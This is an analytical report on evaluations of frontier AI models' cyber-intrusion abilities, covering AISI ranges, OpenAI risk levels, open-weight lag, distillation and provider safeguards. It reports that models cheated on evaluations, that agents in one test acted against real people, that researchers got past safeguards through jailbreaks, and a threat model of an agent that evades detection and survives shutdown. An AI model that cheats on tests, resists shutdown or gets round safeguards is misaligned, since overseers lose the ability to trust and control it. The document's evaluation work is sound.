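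Evasion improved far less. On Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. One possible reason is that a developer or an attacker can rehearse much of the other work in private. A model can look for flaws in its own copy of a program, fail many times and find out immediately when it succeeds. It can't practice against Pellow's security team this way, because the attacker doesn't know exactly what the team watches for and may never find out which action gave him away. If this explanation is right, models' evasion skills will keep lagging behind their ability to find flaws. But the evidence comes from one company's tests of two models, and results from the next release could contradict it.

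AISI also pointed out that an attacker using these models would still have to gain initial access and "avoid or outpace" any team that was watching (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

### Speed, scale and sophistication

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote in June that AI "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". An attacker can gain any one of these without the others, though people often treat them as a single gain.

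Speed means that the same operation takes less time. Suppose Pellow's IT manager installs a patch three days after its release. She is safe if the attackers need five days to write an exploit, but not if a model helps them write the same exploit in six hours. This is presumably why Haigh advised organisations in December 2026 to fix vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems within hours.

Scale means more operations at once. A gang with four skilled members can perhaps work on four companies at a time, whereas a gang with enough agents could work on 400. Even unreliable agents are useful, because criminals often don't care which company they get into. An agent with the 3% success rate calculated above has about an even chance of getting into at least one of 20 similar companies, if the attempts are independent. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure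 within two years* quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, who warned in November that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable".

Sophistication means that attackers can do something they could not do before. A gang that has always bought stolen passwords might, with a model's help, find and use an unknown flaw in Pellow's booking software. That would be new for the gang, but states and the best criminals have done such things for decades. If a model gave a leading intelligence service a method that nobody had thought of, that would be new to everyone. An agency that writes "sophistication" without explanation could mean either, and the two require different defences.

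The NCSC has been more cautious about sophistication than about the other gains. In 2025 it forecast better versions of existing techniques rather than new ones. The summary of *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, lists "speed, scale and efficiency", whereas the June statement had sophistication instead of efficiency. The two texts may simply have had different drafters, but Horne made the same point in his speech, saying that the expected rise in incidents was not because "AI has invented new ways to attack us". A month later AISI reported that models had devised their own techniques to get through Zero Energy. This is some evidence of sophistication in the stronger sense of new techniques, though it comes from a test and doesn't mean that no human specialist could have done the same.

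### Weeks or months without a person

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, formally defines a demanding level of cyber security ability called "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish given only a general aim. The definition sets a high bar for difficulty and strictly limits human help, but it sets no minimum duration, so a model could qualify with an attack that takes less than a day.

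Some researchers set a higher bar, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). Their definition, published in March 2026, describes an agent that could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency. Large state operations can occupy tens or hundreds of skilled people for months or years, so a HACCA would need to be able to do a whole organisation's work as well as have the technical skill.

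Much of what such an agent would need has little to do with breaking in. It would have to:

- set up and maintain the computers it runs on
- coordinate many copies of itself, which must share what they learn without exposing one another
- obtain money and computing power
- avoid detection and survive attempts to shut it down
- adapt and improve its own abilities as defences change

A human operator could do some of these jobs, such as renting the servers. But each intervention leaves traces that might lead investigators back to the operator, so a state that wanted to deny responsibility would have a reason to give the agent more independence. Criminals might well prefer to keep a person in charge and accept the risk.

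The earlier arithmetic gives much worse odds over a long timescale. An agent that takes 1,000 consequential actions over two months, with a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake each time, has only about a 37% chance of getting through them all. It would have to recognise its mistakes early enough to repair them, including those that show no effect for two weeks. A model that finishes a range in 15 hours has little opportunity to make mistakes with such delayed effects.

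In March 2026 the same researchers described HACCAs as systems that might emerge, and gave 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when they would become feasible. They based this on two trends, assuming that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, and that a similar measure for cyber tasks doubles every eight. Faster growth would bring the date forward. But the researchers warned that the tests behind both trends may be poor stand-ins for what a HACCA would have to do. For example, if nobody in the tests was looking for the agent, it could keep doubling the length of the tasks it completes and still get caught in its second week on Pellow's network.

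## How governments test intrusion capability

Britain's AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to small hacking exercises, and now also runs whole simulated attacks, making its tests harder as models improved. Other governments test models too. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint project by AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, to test Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can build a working exploit, one stage of the attack on Pellow Freight. The American measure for "covered frontier models" is classified, so outside readers depend heavily on what AISI publishes.

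### Single tasks, graded by difficulty

Most of AISI's shorter tests are capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a "flag", typically a short string of text, in a target system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. The tasks test skills including website attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

AISI grades each task by the experience a person would normally need to complete it. It compares models over time using 70 of the 96 tasks in its full set, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

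| Level | Who could typically solve it | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little cyber security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with about 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

In that comparison, each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

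Models have moved up these levels quickly. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, with a larger budget of up to 50 million tokens. But the comparison set has only eight expert tasks, so solving one more raises a model's score by 12.5 percentage points.

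A model that passes expert tasks may not be able to do an expert's job, because whoever wrote each task made sure it had a solution.

Cheating can also distort the scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, if a model finds the flag in a file that the testers left behind by accident, an automatic scorer may record a successful attack. Testers therefore need to review what the model did as well as count the flags.

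### The Last Ones

AISI built its 32-step range, The Last Ones, because single tasks can't show whether a model can connect one skill to the next. The range imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The experts who designed it planted a chain of vulnerabilities, so a complete route exists.

The model starts inside the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its objective as copying sensitive data out of a protected internal database. To do this, the model must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials such as passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. The paper describes the original harness as fairly standard. The agent alternates between reasoning and using tools, with ordinary security-testing software installed, and the harness condenses the record of earlier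 work when it gets too long.

Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on a single task in AISI's long-term comparisons. A model solves the range if it completes all 32 steps. AISI also counts the steps completed in unsuccessful runs and marks nine milestones along the chain.

AISI estimated in both April and July that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps, while other accounts give about 14. Both estimates cover the same steps, so the difference probably comes from how people estimated the time rather than from a change to the network. The estimates are only precise enough to say that the work would take about two or three working days.

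AISI published the following results in April and May 2026. The second Mythos entry is for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model.

| Model | Published | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 10 | No completions, average of 16 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 10 | 3 completions, average of 22 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 10 | 6 completions |
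| GPT-5.5 | May | 10 | 3 completions |

Mythos averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. Those seven runs got only a little further than Opus 4.6 did on average, so Mythos's higher average came mostly from the runs it completed.

A second range, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. The first Mythos checkpoint couldn't complete it, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May.

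In July AISI published results for GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model it had tested. On The Last Ones, the model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI warned that this kind of result doesn't show why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the technical skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. A human accomplice could get a model past one hard step fairly easily, but would have to stay much more involved if the model kept losing track of the plan.

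AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, and at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2. Twenty hours of a specialist's time would cost far more. But neither Opus model had finished the range, so the $85 paid for completing only part of it.

### What ten attempts can establish

Mythos completed The Last Ones in three of AISI's ten runs. With so few runs, the model's true success rate could be well above or below 30%. Thousands of runs would give a figure close to the true rate.

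The standard way to find the plausible range is to rule out true rates that would make the result very unlikely. If the true rate were 6.7%, three or more completions in ten attempts would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 65.2%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The rates between these two form a 95% confidence interval. The table gives this interval for several of AISI's results, assuming the attempts are independent.

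| Completions | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 (Opus 4.6) | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 (first Mythos checkpoint, GPT-5.5) | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (newer Mythos checkpoint) | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | 74% to 100% |

The newer Mythos checkpoint had twice as many completions as the first, but the intervals for the two overlap a great deal. Two models that both had a true completion rate of 45% would differ by at least three completions out of ten about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably better, and the main evidence is that it also completed Cooling Tower, which the first one couldn't.

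Counting the steps completed in each run shows how far the model got, which provides more information than recording only whether it finished. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, but that result is compatible with a true completion rate of almost a third, so completions alone hardly separate it from Mythos.

For an attacker, a 30% success rate can be plenty, since only one attempt has to work. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

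1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%

That figure is no more certain than the 30% success rate it is based on. If the true rate is 7%, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 30% of the time, and if it is 65%, more than 99% of the time.

On a range, a failed attempt uses only tokens and time, because the testers can restore the network and start again. An attacker on Pellow's network can't do that. Suppose each failed attempt has a 50% chance of alerting someone who shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of success within five attempts falls from 83% to 46%, and further attempts would add almost nothing, because the attacker will probably have lost access by then. So a single success rate from an undefended range can overstate the danger to a well-monitored company but be about right for a company where nobody reads the alerts.

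### Task length as a yardstick

AISI's cyber time horizon expresses a model's ability as the time human experts would need for the same work. To set a human completion time for each of its single tasks, AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It runs a model on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

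Claude Sonnet 4.5 should succeed at four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble AISI's tasks. The 16 minutes is the expert's working time, not the model's, and the model may still complete some longer tasks. AISI also points out that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

To measure progress, AISI takes the horizon of the best model at each date and fits a curve that doubles at a constant interval. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

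The British government gave a still faster rate in an open letter to business leaders that April, which said that frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. If that figure was rounded from 4.7 months, the rounding raised the implied growth over a year from about sixfold to eightfold. The statement also doesn't mention that the doubling was in the length of short, self-contained hacking tasks that models could do under a tight token limit. Capability in general has no agreed unit in which a doubling could be measured.

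Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, then did much better than even the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI wrote in May that it was unclear whether they were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one. Because the two models appeared almost together, their results can show that ability has jumped but provide very little evidence of how fast it will grow afterwards.

The tests were also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six every time, even under the token limit, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. If a model passes every long task, the set can't show whether its horizon is 15 hours or 150. Few experts had timed themselves on those six tasks, so the estimates of how long they take humans are also weak.

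AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens because without it, models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. The limit also makes old and new models comparable. However, it understates what the newest models can do, since they benefit most from larger budgets, and attackers have no reason to stop at the same limit.

The doubling estimate from before Mythos is more reliable than these problems may suggest. When AISI left out any one model, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software task results of METR, a non-profit that measures AI models' abilities. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran its own cyber study with ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling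 every six months, safety researchers find*.

Although these studies use different tasks and models, they all find that the horizon has been doubling within months. Their absolute horizons are harder to compare. Lyptus found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about three hours at a 50% success rate, but the same model's horizon is always longer at 50% than at AISI's stricter 80%.

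AISI sounded much less cautious in December, writing that there was "currently no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A lack of evidence for a slowdown is weaker than evidence that growth will continue. The results AISI had just published show that progress continued after April, but they came from a new range and covered three models from one company, so they can't be placed on the earlier curve or used to calculate a new doubling time.

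### Defences missing from the first ranges

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI didn't penalise models for actions that would set off an alarm. A model that tried every route at once could score as well as one that moved quietly. The tests therefore didn't measure stealth, so a noisy run on The Last Ones isn't evidence that the model couldn't have been quieter.

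In April, AISI limited its conclusion to these conditions. It wrote that Mythos was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once given network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Pellow's systems might be weakly or well defended, and a company of its size may not know which.

Another reason AISI wanted to add defences was that it expected undefended ranges would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models from one another. It planned new ranges with monitoring, protection software on individual machines and real-time incident response, and had built some of this by December.

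### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has three separately administered parts, for office work, management and research. Help Net Security reports that it also has protections many real companies lack, such as a dedicated workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part and gave them no further guidance.

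AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6.2 Astra and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra both did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in model usage, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its median run cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429.

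AISI intended the models to take over the network's outer machines before reaching its protected internal systems, but a mistake in the router's setup let the models skip that step. They still had no login credentials. AISI treats this as a start from "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker has already got past the outer defences. Real companies have plenty of badly configured routers, and a real intruder would exploit one. But the result provides less evidence than AISI had hoped about getting through the outer layer of a well-run network.

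Several other conditions made the test easier or harder than a real attack.

| Condition in the test | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| No security staff and no response to incidents | Easier |
| Some Windows protections off, and no updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier than a fully updated network |
| Developer's cyber safeguards off | Easier than for a member of the public using the model |
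| Internet access off | Harder |
| No human steering the agent | Harder than for a skilled attacker with the same model |
| Limited budget and harness | Harder than for a well-funded attacker |
| No real users, cloud services or old, forgotten systems | Could go either way |

The last row covers the lack of ordinary user activity. In a real office, hundreds of people log in, open files and mistype their passwords all day. This traffic can hide an intruder's activity, but it also gives an agent more irrelevant detail to sort through. The lack of cloud services is a larger omission, because most organisations now rely on them to check who is logging in, and AISI called a network kept entirely on a company's own premises unusual. Even so, Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

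The internet was off partly because of an earlier incident. AISI used to routinely give agents internet access and switch off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block harmful requests, to see the most a model could do. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one test acted against real people, and resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter controls, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

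AISI described the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what the models can do under these conditions, since a better harness, a bigger budget or human help could all improve the results. But the results don't establish a floor on success against real companies, because AISI hasn't yet published a range with a security team actively defending it. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will isolate the network better and have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

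### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI rates its own models' cyber abilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing obstacles to cyber operations at scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches "Critical", the level above, if it can develop exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish without human help.

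These levels describe what a model could do before OpenAI adds safeguards. A Critical model offered through OpenAI's service may therefore refuse to do much of what earned it the rating. The rating also doesn't mean that anyone has used the model in an attack.

The levels are judgments OpenAI makes by weighing a collection of results, unlike a measurement such as 22 steps out of 32. The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or what score on which test shows that a target was well protected. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for deciding how carefully to guard a model, because guarding it too heavily usually does less harm than guarding it too lightly. But it is a lower standard than showing that the model has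 the ability, and someone who hears only the word "Critical" can't tell which standard the company applied.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the rating, though it isn't obvious which result would benefit it more. A Critical rating brings extra controls and can delay sales, but it also advertises the model as the most powerful on the market. Tests by a government body with no product to sell are therefore useful. Constantin reports that AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

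AISI's results most strongly support one part of OpenAI's definition, because the techniques the models devised on Zero Energy are close to what OpenAI means by new attack strategies. But the definition requires a model to carry out a strategy from start to finish, and the router mistake had let the models skip the start. A model can also qualify through exploits for many critical systems, but showing this takes evidence from many targets. Zero Energy was one network, and Irregular had recorded no successes by GPT-6 Astra against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's rating may well be right, and a company that waited for proof on every point would probably apply its strictest controls too late. AISI's planned test, which starts outside the network, would be its first direct check of whether a model can get through Zero Energy from the beginning.

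## What separates capability from use by attackers

When GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network, AISI learned what the model could do under stated conditions. Warnings about intrusions often also suggest that attackers can get such a model, that they have used one, and that it changed what happened. Each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
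| Tested capability | "A model took over a simulated company network." | A published test, with its conditions |
| Access | "Criminals can get a model that good." | Downloadable weights, or a working way past a provider's safeguards |
| Observed use | "A gang used such a model against Pellow Freight." | Logs, traces, seized files or intelligence that tie the model to the operation |
| Effect | "Without the model, the gang would not have got the contracts." | A comparison with what the gang could have done anyway |

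AISI ran its test with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so a criminal with an ordinary account can't count on the same help. A gang that could download a capable model may not use it, because it already has the Pellow dispatcher's leaked password. Even if the gang uses a model to write its phishing email, the model may not be the reason the attack works, since the dispatcher might have fallen for last year's email too.

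In June, the Five Eyes agencies combined two of these claims, use and effect, in one sentence: "Adversaries are already using AI to move faster and more effectively." Journalists interpreted the statement's forecast differently. In *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, Computer Weekly took it to mean that attackers could be using powerful models within months. Regan wrote in CNN's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* that models capable of major attacks were months away. The agencies had written only that, within months, frontier models would exceed industry expectations and transform attack and defence.

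### Access: the American order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

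The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

By Anthropic's account, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it made the right comparison for judging effect, because blocking a stronger model changes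 little if a weaker one gives an attacker the same help.

The government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting them "no longer required" a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Lutnick said publicly that officials had spent the two weeks of restrictions ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

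When the Five Eyes agencies published their warning on 22 June, no customer anywhere could use Anthropic's two newest models. An order like this would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

### Access: copying by distillation

A model's abilities can also spread without its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In an advisory announced on 8 September (NSA, 2026), the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is also a normal research technique. They object to secret extraction that violates the providers' terms.

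The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes how the companies allegedly hid their activity by opening fraudulent accounts, sending requests through resellers that strip out identifying details, and using a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, the requests automatically switched to another. The agencies judged that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the companies responded to requests for comment.

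The advisory is about how companies train models, so it is relevant to access but provides no evidence that anyone has used a distilled model in an intrusion. Even on access, the link to hacking ability has to be inferred. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models, including Fable 5, for skills such as coding and agentic reasoning. Both are useful to an intruder, but CyberScoop doesn't list exploit writing among the skills Moonshot sought.

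Distilled copies may also be less capable than the originals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that foreign companies could not reproduce the full abilities of American models through distillation but could remove their security protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If he is right, a copy could be more useful to a criminal than the original, even if it performed worse on difficult tasks, because it would refuse fewer requests.

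### Access: how far open-weight models lag

AISI estimated in July that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

The lower figure comes from single tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulation than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline estimate.

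Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the lag held for Mythos, an open-weight model would match its abilities between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, because the two models it tested had caught up with the frontier as it stood in February, before the jump in abilities that came with Mythos.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, slightly ahead of that window. NIST reports that it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with three completions and 22 steps for Mythos in April. One completion in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the completion counts alone don't establish a difference between the two models. The exploit tests show a much clearer gap. On 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution,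 the ability to run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 trailed by so much, but less training compute could produce the same pattern.

GLM-5.3 is the better candidate. On 17 September the American testing centre CAISI ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic went further in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), writing that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". That was about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is inside the window.

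An independent index is slightly less alarming. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 by mid-September, so if Barry counts from the model's release, it matched the frontier of mid-March at the latest, a few weeks before Mythos. Both findings could be right if GLM-5.3 builds exploits about as well as Mythos did but is weaker at other cyber tasks.

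There is less evidence about attacks on whole networks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at some multistage attacks, and that the model broke its instructions in separate tests. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, the testing company Vals found in November that an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks on simulated company networks, against 81% for Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. The article adds that the models were carrying out multistage instructions. A model that follows instructions well may still be poor at making its own plan.

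On balance, the estimate held up well for building exploits, but it is less certain, though plausible, for whole intrusions. This doesn't mean open-weight models had caught up with the frontier of late 2026. By the time open-weight models were approaching Mythos Preview, AISI was testing closed models on Zero Energy, which it built to be harder than anything Mythos had completed.

Private access is harder to judge because a government may have unreleased models that outsiders can't test, so estimates vary widely. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a think-tank report from mid-2026, found that most assessments put China either already at this level or slightly less than a year away.

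### Provider safeguards

An attacker who can't get a suitable open-weight model has to get past a provider's safeguards. Anthropic trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation. It sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the limit still gets nothing dangerous. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

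A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. The difference matters a great deal for complex intrusions, which involve many steps. A narrow jailbreak might give the gang at Pellow Freight one exploit, but the gang would also need help with the other steps, from exploring the network to reaching the contracts server. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it thought no model could be made completely resistant.

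After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. Suppose 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

A 1% failure rate in a model's safeguards is much more dangerous where nobody is monitoring the account. A monitored account that sends 99 blocked requests in a row is easy to notice, and the provider can close it long before the hundredth request. According to Anthropic, the few answers that get through may also lack the detail an attacker needs.

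Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They were comparing a competitor's product with their own, so their exact figures deserve some caution, but government testers had similar experiences with other open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, the testers asked again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network.

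### Skill and cost

AISI tested what the Astra models could do alone. As Help Net Security points out, it did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. Before the models began, specialists had installed them, connected their tools, set their objective and placed them inside a network. Criminals would have to do that work themselves, then avoid detection and turn the stolen data into money. Mathur warns that such barriers may do little to stop an attack.

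An attacker can still have much to do after a model has done the hard technical part. In one experiment, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that finding the flaw was one step of several, and that an attacker would still have to get the right person to visit. Pellow's dispatcher would have to open the page in Firefox, and even then the attacker wouldn't get the contracts, which aren't on her computer.

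Computing costs are a much weaker barrier. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the Claude models. Vals put the cost of one attack in its tests at $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. Even if only one in 20 attempts succeeded, at $3 per attempt each success would cost an average of $60 in computing, which is trivial next to a ransom.

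Those prices leave out most of an attacker's expenses, which include servers, staff and money laundering. Failed attempts on a live network can also expose the attacker.

### When older methods already work

Attackers with a good model, the skill to use it and plenty of money may still have little reason to change their methods. Most incidents at large organisations still begin with familiar methods such as phishing, as the NCSC's figures showed. If the gang can log in to Pellow with a leaked password, it doesn't need a model that finds unknown flaws to get in.

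This argument casts more doubt on claims that AI changed the outcome of an attack than on claims that attackers used it. A gang that already has a working phishing message may still have a model translate it into six languages, because that takes only a minute. Investigators could then truthfully report that AI played a part in the attack, even if the original message would have worked just as well. The model would have changed the outcome if it let the gang reach 600 companies instead of 60, but nobody could tell that by examining Pellow alone.

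A frontier model used in an intrusion should also be compared with the next best tool. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks has "capability gain" as its first criterion, meaning how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The same test can be applied to intrusions. If a gang used the best model available for a job that a free one could do, the case is evidence that attackers use frontier models, but very weak evidence that the model's extra capability made a difference.

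### How investigators recognise AI use

Investigators have four main sources of evidence, and each misses something different.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Requests, answers, times and accounts | Other providers' models, and often what happened on the victim's network | No log at any provider if the attacker runs the model privately |
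| Traces on victims' systems | Commands, malicious files and the pace of activity | Advice that a person typed in by hand, and anything the intruder erased | The same traces, but no provider to confirm them |
| Seized material | Tools, notes and saved conversations | Groups that nobody has caught | Perhaps the only direct proof of which model ran |
| Intelligence | Plans and private discussion of tools | Groups outside the service's view | Still useful, but often secret |

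Provider logs are the fullest record of what a person asked a model to do. But if an attacker splits an operation into small, innocent-looking requests and spreads them over several accounts, each request may look like ordinary IT work. When requests come through the resellers and transfer stations described in the distillation advisory, a provider may see a suspicious request without knowing who sent it. These services can hide a spy as effectively as they hide a company copying a model.

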